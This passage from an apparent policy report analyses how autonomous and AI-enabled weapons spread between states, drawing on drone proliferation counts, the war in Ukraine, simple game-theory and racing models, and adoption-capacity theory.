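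However, Scharre disagreed that there was an AI arms race. In earlier races, states had spent escalating sums on battleships or nuclear weapons. He saw no similar spending on AI, because armed forces were mostly trying to import commercial technology. He also stressed that states can choose how to use AI. His prediction covers military AI in general, so even software that schedules truck repairs would count towards it. He gave no date and did not predict how many states would have autonomous weapons.

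### Armed drones as a comparison

Armed drones are a useful comparison because experts made dated forecasts about them and researchers have since counted the states that acquired them. In May 2014, *Every Country Will Have Armed Drones Within 10 Years* (Tucker, 2014) reported several experts' forecasts of how far the technology would spread. Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics and AI, said that every country would have armed drones within ten years. Sam Brannen, a defence analyst, thought every country could have access to something like the American Predator within five years, and to heavier aircraft within five to ten. Mary Cummings, a professor and former Navy pilot, thought most countries could own armed drones by 2024 but that it was premature to say they would, because the aircraft and their ground stations were expensive.

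The counts below come from two groups of researchers. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, from the University of Pennsylvania, covers the years up to 2019. *Civilian casualties continue to rise as armed MALE drones spread*, from Drone Wars UK, covers later years and includes only medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones, which are large reusable aircraft such as the American Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2.

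| Date | States with armed drones | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2011 | 3 | University of Pennsylvania |
| End of 2019 | 21 | University of Pennsylvania, adding its 18 new owners to the first 3 |
| Start of 2021 | 20 | Drone Wars UK |
| May 2022 | 26, of which 4 may not have had working drones | Drone Wars UK |
| March 2023 | 34 | Drone Wars UK |
| End of 2023 | 43 | Drone Wars UK |
| Late 2026 | 54 | Drone Wars UK |

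The total falls by one between 2019 and 2021 because the two groups count differently, not because a state gave up its drones. Even the latest total includes the Libyan National Army, one side in a divided country.

Sharkey's ten-year forecast was wrong for large drones, since fewer than a quarter of the world's states operated them when the ten years ended. Cummings was closer because she distinguished what states could do from what they would do. Brannen's forecast is hard to fault because it was about "access" to drones, and a state that could have bought one but chose not to still had access.

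Extending a past trend would not have worked well either. Between 2011 and 2019, about two states a year acquired armed drones, and extending that pace from the end of 2019 would have given a forecast of about 35 states by the end of 2026. From 2021 to 2023 the pace was nearly eight states a year, and extending that would have given about 66. The total of 54 is far from both forecasts.

Drone Wars UK offers several possible reasons for the recent slowdown. Baykar, the main Turkish manufacturer, may not be able to build drones fast enough. Most states that want large armed drones and can afford them may already have them. At least two states signed contracts and then apparently could not pay. Some governments may also be waiting to see whether cheaper one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they hit a target, would serve them better.

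Forecasts based on signed contracts did better than either trend. In March 2025, Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) listed expected new operators with dates, including Kuwait and Angola for 2025 and Croatia and Belgium for 2026. By late 2026, Kuwait, Croatia and Belgium had joined the list of operators, but Angola had not. Three out of four is a good result, but it covers less than two years and a weapon that states need a visible contract to obtain.

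The experts of 2014 were partly right about how the weapons would spread. Sharkey expected them to spread quickly once countries like China exported them, and China did become the main early supplier. ThePrint's *China has become a major exporter of armed drones* reports that 11 of the 18 states that obtained armed drones from 2011 to 2019 were customers of China. But none of the experts Tucker quoted mentioned Türkiye, which later took over the market and supplied 21 of the 28 states that Drone Wars UK counts as new operators in the past five years. *The Geopolitics of Drone Exports* (Tank, Funaiole and colleagues, 2025) reports that by September 2025 Türkiye led the world in drone exports, ahead of China, the United States, Iran and Israel.

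Low prices helped drones spread. Digi24's *Atacurile fantomă și armatele invizibile ale războiului modern*, a Romanian summary of an investigation by The Guardian, puts the price of a large Turkish drone at $2 million to $5 million, compared with $80 million to $300 million for an American fighter jet. *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) examined the spread of armed drones from 1994 to 2019 and found that security threats such as terrorism were not its only cause. Drone Wars UK thought in 2022 that Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Turkmenistan had bought theirs mainly for prestige, because it found no evidence that the drones were operational.

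### Where the comparison fails

Armed drones spread after 2011 from three states, but automatic air defences, which are a type of autonomous weapon, were already widespread by 2017. Only a narrower group of autonomous weapons, such as AI-controlled weapons that attack people or vehicles, could now spread as armed drones did.

Autonomy could spread much faster than drones did, because a state that already has guided munitions may need only a software update to add it, while a large drone requires a supplier, an airfield and trained crews. Algorithms can also be copied without factories, so a shortage of factory capacity in Türkiye, which can slow the spread of aircraft, would not slow theirs.

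AI-controlled weapons that work well could also spread more slowly. Scharre pointed out that armed forces have very little data about real wartime conditions on which to test AI, and that a system can do well in training and then fail when its surroundings change only slightly. A drone with a human pilot depends less on such data because the pilot can adapt. Software that recognises tanks is easy to copy but takes much longer to make reliable in smoke, snow or a crowded street, so counting the states that have it would overstate how many can use it well.

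Drones are also easier to count, but even the number of states with attack drones is uncertain. According to Digi24, neither states nor manufacturers have to announce sales, and Chris Cole, the director of Drone Wars UK, thinks the true number is probably much higher than his list shows. One reason is that the list, which is the best available record of drone proliferation, omits loitering munitions. These are the drones most relevant to this report, because some can select their own targets.

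In 2014 Peter Singer, another of the experts Tucker quoted, expected a "fuzzy line" between drones and cruise missiles, and that line has since blurred. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* describes how advances in guidance and propulsion are making one-way attack drones more like short-range missiles.

### Turning a prediction into a question

The forecast "Many countries will develop AI-controlled weapons" can be judged true or false only after someone specifies how many countries count as "many", whether buying a weapon counts as developing it, what the weapon must be able to do, the deadline, and which source will be used to check the result.

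Suppose the question is whether at least 20 states will own a weapon that can attack without a person approving each target, by the end of 2026 and according to a published survey. Air defences alone had already made the answer yes in 2017, so a forecaster could get the question right without having foreseen anything. Other versions give different answers:

| What the question counts | Threshold | Source that settles it | Answer |
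|---|---|---|---|
| States with a framework for governing military AI | 20 | MacKenzie's map | Yes, 45 |
| States with automatic air defences | 20 | Boulanin and Verbruggen's survey | Yes in 2017, at least 89 |
| States that have begun work on a loitering munition that can attack alone | 20 | The same survey | No in 2017, with 4 known |
| States that have begun work on such a munition | 3 | The same survey | Yes in 2017 |
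| States whose AI-controlled weapon has attacked people or vehicles without approval | 20 | Official admissions or independent investigations | Almost certainly no by late 2026 |

Estimates of how many countries have armed drones depend on whether they include countries still developing them. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2017) wrote that more than 30 nations "have or are developing" armed drones. An undated CNAS overview put the number of countries with armed drones at just over 10, and the number with programmes in development at another 20. Counting only the countries that had armed drones would therefore have given about a third of the combined total.

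A small change in the date can also reverse the answer. The answer to "Do 50 states operate large armed drones?" would have been no in March 2025, when Drone Wars UK knew of 48, and yes in late 2026.

The choice of source may matter most when judging forecasts about autonomous weapons. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) contains a map of places where armed forces have allegedly deployed "fully or near fully autonomous" AI-powered weapons. If forecasters used that map to decide whether autonomous weapons had been deployed, an allegation about a nearly autonomous weapon would be enough for a yes. If they accepted only a government's admission, the answer could stay no for decades even if dozens of armies were using the weapons.

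A better question would be whether, by 31 December 2030, at least 20 states will hold a weapon that uses machine learning to select people or vehicles and can attack them without a person approving each target. Evidence for each state would have to come from an official statement or an independent technical examination of the weapon. Because that evidence would probably cover only some states, the question would also need a third outcome, "unresolved", so that secrecy did not count as proof that the weapons do not exist.

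### Which predictions came true

| Prediction | Kind of claim | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Every country will have armed drones within ten years (Sharkey, 2014) | Numerical forecast | Wrong for large drones |
| Autonomous weapons will be feasible within years (open letter, 2015) | Judgement about technology | Probably right |
| They will become cheap and ubiquitous (open letter, 2015) | Argument from incentives | Not so far |
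| Terrorists and warlords will get them (open letter, 2015) | Argument from incentives | Not shown so far |
| Wars will become larger and faster than people can comprehend (founders' letter, 2017) | Argument from incentives | Too vague to judge |
| States will not agree on a strong ban in the near term (Brundage and colleagues, 2018) | Judgement about politics | Right |
| Announced programmes are the start of an arms race (Future of Life Institute, 2019) | Extrapolation from programmes | Too vague to judge |
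| A rush to build the weapons could lead to catastrophic algorithmic warfare (Pandya, 2019, as OODA Loop reports it) | Argument from incentives | Too vague to judge |
| Military AI will be as widespread as computers (Scharre, 2019) | Argument from incentives | Right in direction, with no agreed measure |

The prediction about a ban has held up best. Eight years later, states have no binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and the Geneva group's non-binding report fits the second half of the prediction, about weaker norms. This was also one of the safer predictions, because the talks run by consensus and opponents of a ban had already stated their position.

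The 2015 claim about feasibility is probably right, though the evidence is weaker than it first appears. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) reports that in May 2021 Israel used the world's first AI-guided swarm of armed drones in combat. "AI-guided" could mean that software chose the targets, or only that it coordinated the flight. The activists in the Associated Press report are more direct. If they are right about a few deployments, the weapons arrived within about eleven years, which most people would accept as "years, not decades".

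The same letter's forecast of how common the weapons would become has been less accurate. Just Security's *Drones Are Changing How Wars Harm Civilians* finds that people still operate most drones on today's battlefields, although armed forces are pushing for more autonomy. Cheap armed drones did become common, much as the signatories expected of autonomous weapons, but the letter expressly excludes remotely piloted drones. Someone who remembers only its comparison with Kalashnikovs could easily mistake the spread of piloted drones for what the signatories predicted.

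The record on armed groups is similar. The Cipher Brief's *Cheap Drones, Expensive Consequences*, an opinion piece, describes attacks by the Houthis in Yemen and by Islamic State, which dropped explosives from modified commercial drones. None of its examples shows that a drone chose its own target. The examples also don't confirm the 2018 scenarios, because Brundage and colleagues already knew that Islamic State and Hamas had attacked with drones. The 2015 letter said it was "only a matter of time" before terrorists got autonomous weapons, a forecast that can't be proved wrong because it has no deadline.

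More recent predictions have the same weakness. *A+AI* (2024) says AI control of autonomous weapons may already be happening and, if not, is "almost certain to happen soon", a prediction that fits almost any evidence.

Whether an arms race has begun depends on how the term is defined. The programmes of 2019 already looked like one if it means that rival states spend more on military AI because they fear falling behind, but not if it means, as it did for Scharre, escalating spending on the scale of battleships or nuclear weapons. Neither side set a level of spending or a number of weapons that would settle the dispute, so both can still claim to have been right.

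## Why rivalry pushes states towards weapons that need no operator

Rivalry can change how armies fight even if their spending never amounts to an arms race. In Ukraine, each side keeps finding ways to stop the other's drones, and each responds by letting software do more of the flying. Jamming, a shortage of trained operators, the speed of some attacks and the number of cheap drones all gave both governments practical reasons to rely less on human operators, and neither had to decide in principle that machines should choose targets.

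### Jamming cuts the link to the operator

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone watches live video from its camera and steers it by radio. A jammer drowns out the video and the commands by broadcasting strong noise on the same frequencies. Portable Russian jammers protect a valuable vehicle or position within about 200 to 300 metres, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS based on interviews with Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. A pilot can therefore fly for kilometres without trouble and lose contact with the drone just before it hits.

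Software took over the final approach to the target first. With a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot finds a truck on the screen and flips a switch. One algorithm then tracks the truck while another flies the drone into it. If the pilot flips the switch before the drone comes within the jammer's range, the drone can still hit the truck after losing its link. The pilot still chooses the target, so the drone remains an ordinary guided weapon.

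Jamming also blocks satellite positioning, so drones need another way to navigate. Some find their position by comparing roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images, according to Ukraine's defence ministry (cited in Euromaidan Press, 2026). Weapons without such a backup can lose most of their accuracy. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russian jamming cut the accuracy of Excalibur, an American guided artillery shell, from 70 per cent to 6 per cent at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive.

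Most figures on how well terminal guidance works come from people who make or use it:

| Measure | Figure | Where CSIS got it |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes that succeed without autonomous navigation | About 10 to 20 per cent | Ukrainian military and manufacturers |
| Strikes that succeed with it | About 70 to 80 per cent | Ukrainian military and manufacturers |
| Success of most small, cheap FPV missions | 10 to 15 per cent | Ukrainian front-line operators |
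| Success of highly skilled FPV pilots | 30 to 50 per cent | Ukrainian front-line operators |
| Drones needed per target | One or two, down from eight or nine | Ukrainian military and manufacturers |
| Fastest vehicle that the VGI-9 guidance system can hit | 80 km/h | Manufacturers |

These estimates come from interviews, not from a trial comparing the same pilots on similar targets with and without the software. The gain also depends on the pilot, since a success rate of 70 to 80 per cent is only about twice what a highly skilled pilot achieves by hand. A strike counts as successful if the drone lands within what operators call a reasonable radius, so a successful strike may disable a tank without destroying it.

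The estimates describe the war up to early 2025, when few drones had the software. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Target lock, which keeps a drone on a target the pilot has marked, has since become common. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that many Ukrainian drones use it, according to УНІАН's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* cites a pilot with the call sign Mex, who told Reuters that he had hit what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away and that there was "absolutely no way" he could have done so unaided. The target only appeared to be a Russian tank, and the software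 can reliably carry out a pilot's choice even if the pilot has misidentified the target.

Armies can also respond to jamming without making drones autonomous, by replacing the radio link with one that is harder to jam. A fibre-optic drone trails a thin cable that carries its video and commands. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Russia expanded production of such drones from November 2024 and that they fly 10 to 25 kilometres, with some reports of 50 or even 65. The cable makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to control, but a person can steer it until impact.

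A supplier can cut the link too. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, found that Russia became less able to hit Ukrainian supply lines at long range after SpaceX blocked Russian users of its Starlink satellite network on 1 February 2026. Russian forces responded by looking for other ways to keep operators connected to their drones, such as networks of radios that relay a signal.

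Other cases come closer to removing the operator from the choice of target. УНІАН reports that Ukraine says some drones in its June 2025 attack on Russian airbases lost their signal, used AI to continue along a planned route, and armed their warheads automatically when they detected their targets. People had planned the routes, so it is unclear how much the software chose. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that a Russian Molniya drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three people, and that an analysis of the wreckage showed the drone had selected its own target. If this is right, an AI-controlled weapon has killed people without anyone approving that attack. But the claim comes from the country that was attacked, and wreckage alone can rarely prove who or what chose the target.

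### Trained operators are scarce

Russia has far more soldiers than Ukraine, and Ukrainian commanders told CSIS that their central aim was to take people out of direct combat. Remote control can do this without autonomy. In December 2024, near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People steered every machine from a distance, so replacing infantry this way can leave an army short of operators instead.

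FPV drones make the shortage worse because they are hard to fly. A pilot has to control pitch, roll, yaw and throttle by hand, often under fire. Software can steady the aircraft and fly the final approach, while the pilot still chooses the target. CSIS's interviewees said soldiers can learn to use these functions in thirty minutes to a day.

Kostiuk and colleagues conclude, by contrast, that the biggest lesson from Ukraine is to train people early because training cannot be shortened. Both findings can hold if the software simplifies flying but not the rest of the job. An operator of Ukraine's Lyutyi drone receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages for a long-range strike on a Russian refinery, and a typical route for such drones has more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences. Analysts and intelligence officers do much of the work before take-off, and when CSIS spoke to a Lyutyi operator, people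 still flew most of the final approach.

Terminal guidance also lets a pilot attack several times as many targets in a day, because each hit takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. This eases the shortage while a person still picks every target, so it weakens the case for letting software pick them. The case is stronger if an army wants one person to direct many drones at once. УНІАН describes this as a possible benefit of autonomy for Ukraine's smaller army.

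### Some attacks come faster than people can react

The video from an FPV drone can reach its pilot two or three seconds late. In that time, a truck at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres, so the pilot is steering towards a place the truck has already left. Software on board the drone avoids this delay. It needs to take over only the steering, and a person can still decide whether the truck is a legitimate target.

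People decide little more than when and where to switch on systems that defend against incoming weapons, such as the automatic guns and vehicle protection systems already in service. The Fourth Law, a drone company, told CSIS that it wants to automate drones in the same way. Its sentry drones would wait in front of a trench, watch the sky, and take off by themselves to destroy an approaching FPV drone.

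Scharre warned in 2019 of an "arms race in speed", in which states push people further out of the loop to act faster than their competitors. Speed depends on rivalry more directly than the other pressures do, because how fast an army must act depends on how fast its enemy can. If one army cuts the time between spotting a target and firing from minutes to seconds, an opponent that still takes minutes may lose its guns before it can use them. Kostiuk and colleagues describe a race towards command centres that could gather data from every reconnaissance drone and assign drones, ground robots and artillery within seconds. Armies could then attack at speeds they have so far mostly needed for interception. But many attacks are less urgent. A fuel depot will still be there after an officer has checked a map, so automating that strike gains a commander much less than automating the defence of a tank.

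### Cheap weapons in large numbers cannot each have a pilot

Osborne reports in *Ukraine Uses 80% Drones For Russian Target Strikes* that, according to Ukrainian defence officials, drones struck more than 800,000 Russian targets in 2025, about 80 per cent of all the targets Ukrainian forces hit. The figure comes from one side in the war, but if it is roughly correct, Ukrainian drones hit about 2,200 targets a day while people flew most of them by hand. An army can therefore use very large numbers of drones without autonomy if it has enough pilots and spreads the attacks over time.

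States have a reason to adopt autonomy when many drones have to attack together. Software first keeps the drones apart and on course, then divides the targets among them. A person can still mark every target for a group of eight. With a group of a hundred, that person has less time to check each target and may be tempted to approve an area and a type of vehicle instead. The software then selects the individual vehicles, which makes the drones autonomous weapons.

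Armies in Ukraine are still far from using large autonomous swarms. Kostiuk and colleagues report that coordinated groups there usually contained three to eight drones, and CSIS found only small-scale experiments with swarms whose members decide and adapt together. But governments have planned for larger numbers. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* describes the Pentagon's Replicator programme, which aimed to deploy thousands or tens of thousands of uncrewed vehicles within 18 to 24 months.

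### A game between two states

These pressures would exist for one state fighting alone against a jammer. A simple game shows what rivalry adds. Two states each decide whether to adopt weapons that select their own targets or to refrain, and neither knows the other's choice. The first number in each cell is state A's payoff and the second is state B's:

| | B refrains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
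| **A adopts** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B refrains, A gets 4 by adopting and 3 by refraining. If B adopts, A gets 2 by adopting and 1 by refraining. A therefore adopts regardless of what it expects B to do, and B reasons in the same way. Both end up with 2, though each would have got 3 if both had refrained. Trust does not change this outcome, because a state that is certain its rival will refrain still gains a point by adopting.

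Suppose that adopting alone is worth only 2.5, perhaps because the weapons are unreliable or allies object to them. If B refrains, A does better to refrain, since 3 is more than 2.5. If B adopts, A still does better to adopt. Joint restraint is now stable, but so is joint adoption, and the outcome depends on what each state expects of the other. If A thinks B will refrain with probability p, refraining is worth an average of 1 + 2p to A and adopting is worth 2 + 0.5p. Refraining is better only if p is above two-thirds. A state that sees a 60 per cent chance that its rival will refrain will therefore adopt, even though it would prefer that both refrain.

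The remedy depends on the payoff for adopting alone. If it is 2.5, inspections and credible promises can be enough, because each side only needs reassurance. If it is 4, somebody has to change the payoffs, for example through penalties or the threat that the rival will adopt too.

That threat works only if the rival notices the adoption. Suppose the states play the game every year and each will adopt permanently once it discovers that the other has done so. A state that adopts secretly gains one point a year until its rival finds out and loses one point a year afterwards. If the rival finds out after one year, restraint is the better choice for any state that values each year at least half as much as the year before. If discovery takes five years, that threshold rises from half to 87 per cent. A state that adopts through a software update may leave no public trace, so discovery could easily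 be slow.

The game that states are in depends mainly on how much a state gains by adopting alone. The Ukrainian hit rates do not measure this gain, because they compare drones with and without help on the final approach, and a person chooses the target in both cases. Measuring it would require comparing drones that choose their own targets with drones that follow a target an operator has marked. If choosing its own targets adds little to a drone's success, the payoff for adopting alone may be closer to 2.5. A large and lasting advantage would make it closer to 4.

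Governments' behaviour also gives some evidence of which game they are in. A state that has the technology, believes its rivals do not, and still refrains is probably not in the version where arming alone scores 4. Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States behaved somewhat like this when they cancelled their early autonomous munitions, though not only out of restraint. Willingness to accept inspections would also be evidence, since a state that wants only reassurance benefits from proving its own restraint. A promise to refrain if others do is very weak evidence, because a government has reason to make it in either game.

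The game also leaves out jamming, which may be its most serious omission in the case of Ukraine. A state whose enemy jams its drones gains from autonomy even if that enemy never adopts it. Two states could promise not to build autonomous weapons, keep the promise at first, and still push each other towards breaking it by improving their jammers.

### Racing and precautions

The two-state game covers whether states adopt a weapon but not how carefully they build it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how much care teams choose to take when racing to build the first very powerful AI, and said the model could also apply to other technology races.

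In the model, n teams compete. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 0, a rival's success is as good as the team's own, and when e is 1, it is as bad as a disaster.

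Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that figure is 1 or more, teams choose complete safety. More competitors therefore mean fewer precautions. Each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to cause a disaster through its own cuts, while the advantage it gets from a cut stays the same.

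Information makes the race more dangerous. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a race with maximum enmity (e = 1) in which skill counts for more than risk-taking (μ = 2):

| What teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks, and a leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. But more teams do not always increase the danger. If teams know only their own capability, enmity is moderate (e = 0.5) and skill matters a great deal (μ = 5), the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1 per cent with five. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

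If the model holds for weapons, there is reason to worry as more states join the competition. Scharre similarly warns, without the mathematics, that states may skip testing to field a system before a competitor does. But according to an explainer on the EA Forum, the model applies only to technologies where the first team gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and where cutting precautions speeds up the work. Autonomous weapons may well meet the second condition, but they fit the first much less well, because fielding a new drone first does not end the contest and several states can have such drones at once.

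Armstrong and colleagues also treat a disaster as equally bad for everyone, but a weapon that fails may hit either the troops who launched it or civilians in another country. An army has strong reasons to keep its drones from hitting its own troops, but weaker reasons to protect foreign civilians if its government is callous. So the model could overstate carelessness about the first kind of failure and understate it about the second.

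The model also treats precautions purely as a delay, whereas testing makes a munition more likely to hit its target, so an army that skips it may lose the advantage it was racing for. Human approval is more like the precautions in the model, because waiting for it when communications are jammed can mean missing the target. States might therefore test their weapons thoroughly and still remove human approval.

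### Why armies may keep the operator

Officers have their own reasons to want control, apart from law or ethics. Scharre argues that a weapon is not very useful to the military that deploys it if it slips out of human control, if it might not work, or if the enemy could hack it. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could threaten Ukrainian troops or civilians if an error occurs on the way. Both armies add to the problem by using inflatable tanks and false artillery positions as decoys, and CSIS found that Ukrainian developers had to keep retraining their recognition software as disguises changed.

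Practice in Ukraine largely supports this. Kostiuk and colleagues found that both armies had used AI mainly to speed up analysis, navigation and the final approach, while people still made the lethal decisions. They judged small teams of people and machines more workable than autonomous swarms. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reported in June that pilots still flew drones to their targets by hand and that full autonomy, though perhaps technically possible, was hardly desirable for the military. Zhluktenko likewise said all the systems then in the field kept a person in the loop to a significant degree. These are mostly accounts of Ukrainian practice, and Ukrainian officers have a reason to reassure the Western governments that arm them. Even so, Ukraine's army has mostly kept its operators, although a shortage of soldiers and constant jamming give it about as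 strong a motive to remove them as any army could have.

Restraint elsewhere is weaker evidence that generals value control. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* counts at least 24 models of loitering munition across 16 countries, which leaves out most of the world's states. But many of those states are at peace, face no jamming and have little money for new weapons, so their generals may have had no need to give up control, whether or not they value it.

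The preference for human control also depends on whether the radio link works. When it does, an officer will often choose a drone steered by a person over one that steers itself. Once jamming has cut the link, the choice is between a drone that finishes the attack alone and one that crashes. The expert in UNN's article does not expect operators to disappear even in the medium term. He says they will still guide the drone to the target area, but if contact then fails, the drone will search for the target and identify it by itself. If it then attacks without anyone confirming the target, it is an autonomous weapon even though it has an operator.

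## How the capability passes from one state to another

A drone that finds its own target needs an aircraft, targeting software and people who know how to use both. A state can get these separately, from different places. A state that acquires the aircraft may not have an autonomous weapon yet, and if it later adds the software, it may not understand the software well enough to control it.

### Building, buying and copying

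Ukraine is the clearest recent case of domestic development. Its engineers wrote terminal-guidance software during the war and could see how each version worked at the front. A state at peace can lack this constant testing even if it spends more than Ukraine. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, cites reports that Ukrainian AI and drone systems routinely outperform those of Western companies.

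States without such an industry can buy finished weapons. *The Strategic Imperative of Inclusion* (Soliman, 2025) reports that by the end of 2024 the Turkish company Baykar had signed agreements to export its Bayraktar TB2 drone to 35 countries. A crew flies the TB2 remotely and chooses its targets, although the paper calls it an autonomous system. These sales therefore spread armed drones but not the ability to attack autonomously. They also give the buyer trained crews and a supplier that could later offer more autonomous software for the aircraft.

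Joint production can pass on more than a sale does, because the partner learns how to make the weapon. Bego describes Ukraine's partnerships with large European defence contractors and its deals with the United States and in the Middle East, which are meant to expand production and export Ukrainian knowledge. Ukraine also shares knowledge by sending drone specialists abroad, as it did in March 2026 to help Gulf states defend themselves against Iranian drones. How much autonomous capability a partner gains depends on the contract, because one country may keep the targeting code to itself even when both build the airframe.

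Armies also adapt commercial products. Asia Times reports that people sometimes build FPV drones for a few hundred dollars from parts they buy online. CTC Sentinel (2025), a journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, lists camera drones such as the DJI Mavic among the consumer models that have become weapons in Ukraine. Armies can adapt software too. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes AI models that anyone can download, and Bego reports that the Chinese army now uses them as the basis for some of its experiments with drone autonomy. Experiments are a long way from a working weapon, but another country's army could start the same work without a contract or permission.

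Between 2022 and 2026, the design of the Shahed-136, an Iranian one-way attack drone, spread to both Russia and the United States. Russia acquired the technology in 2022, and in 2026 it advertised a goal of making up to 1,000 of its own version every day. The American version, LUCAS, is the best-documented copy of recent years. Horowitz and Kahn report in *First Ukraine, Now Iran* that the United States reverse-engineered the Shahed to make it. The Pentagon took eighteen months to get LUCAS through its purchasing system, gave it to forces in the Middle East in December 2025 and first used it in the attack on Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

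Horowitz and Kahn do not describe LUCAS as choosing its own targets, so this case shows only how fast an aircraft can spread. Copying an autonomous munition could also spread its software. A munition that recognises targets without a radio link has to carry the trained recognition program on board. An enemy who recovers one intact may be able to extract that program, unless the maker has protected it, but would not get the training images or test results, which stay with the maker.

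### What limits adoption

A state can have access to a weapon and still fail to use it. *The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) explains this with adoption-capacity theory, which holds that a state needs both the money to buy or build a military innovation and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training or operations to suit it. High costs favour rich states, but the need for deep reorganisation can hurt the strongest armed forces most, because they have the most invested in the old way of fighting.

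The aircraft carrier required both. Britain's navy invented it but used its aircraft mainly to spot targets for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies saw that it could serve as a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of the book, most states preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles. The last two rows of this table apply the theory to autonomous weapons:

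| Innovation | Money needed | Reorganisation needed | Who adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier warfare | Much | Much | Very few navies |
| Nuclear weapons | Much | Little | Few states; many that could build them rely on American protection |
| Suicide bombing | Little | Much, for established groups | Al-Qaeda, but not the older IRA or ETA |
| Cheap loitering munition | Little | Little | Potentially most states |
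| Large coordinated swarm | Much, mainly for software and integration | Much | Probably few states at first |

Horowitz adapted the theory to AI in a 2018 article. He asked what the hardware costs, whether commercial firms are developing the underlying technology anyway, and whether adoption would threaten an armed force's view of its main task or the status of its leading members, such as fighter pilots.

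By these tests, a cheap loitering munition should spread widely. A Shahed costs $20,000 to $50,000, while an American Tomahawk cruise missile costs about $2 million. Commercial factories can make many of the parts. An army can also use such weapons much as it uses artillery or missiles, without changing who commands whom. States that could never afford a modern air force can therefore acquire them. Terminal guidance may even make adoption easier, since operators then need less skill.

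A large swarm is much harder to develop. Its software has to reassign tasks as the enemy shoots drones down, and it has to work with satellites, crewed aircraft and other sensors. Companies and universities have swarm algorithms, but their drones seldom come under fire. Horowitz adds in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power* that replacing a few expensive fighters with swarms, each overseen by one pilot, would be extremely disruptive for the American air force, much more so than adopting software that helps people identify targets.

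The United States and China are the most likely to be able to afford the research for a large swarm, and Russia may be able to as well. Even if these countries develop one, their generals may not reorganise their forces around it. Rich countries with few soldiers, such as Australia, have a strong motive to reorganise but may have to buy much of the technology. Ukraine has already reorganised much of its army around drones, but it still coordinates only a few at a time.

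American spending fits the theory fairly well. The United States adopted LUCAS quickly, and Horowitz and Kahn put its spending on fielding cheap precision weapons at less than 0.5 per cent of its defence budget. The country could add LUCAS without rebuilding its forces around the weapon. The organisational half of the theory is harder to test, because an analyst can always blame a failure afterwards on the organisation's inability to change. Horowitz acknowledges that arguments about military culture can be circular in this way.

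The theory also explains less about whether a state will use the weapon with care. Horowitz writes that armed forces will need trained people who can check the quality and reliability of AI, but a government can leave those posts empty and still launch the munition. States can therefore skip the reorganisation needed to control the weapon more easily than the reorganisation needed to make it useful.

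### Targeting ability from commercial AI models

American policy on dangerous uses of AI has often focused on whether a model could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that controls designed for that danger miss a more immediate one. Foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, can help armies find, identify and watch people.

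One such control is a compute threshold, which applies to any model trained with more than a set number of operations. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models above 10²⁶ operations. Khlaaf and colleagues object that almost no existing model reached that figure, that developers can match the performance of large models with less computing, and that an army may do better with a small model trained for one task.

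Another control would be to keep a model's weights secret. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model. Khlaaf and colleagues object that attackers can extract training data and parameters from a model by sending it questions and studying its replies, and that the public can use commercial models even when their weights are secret.

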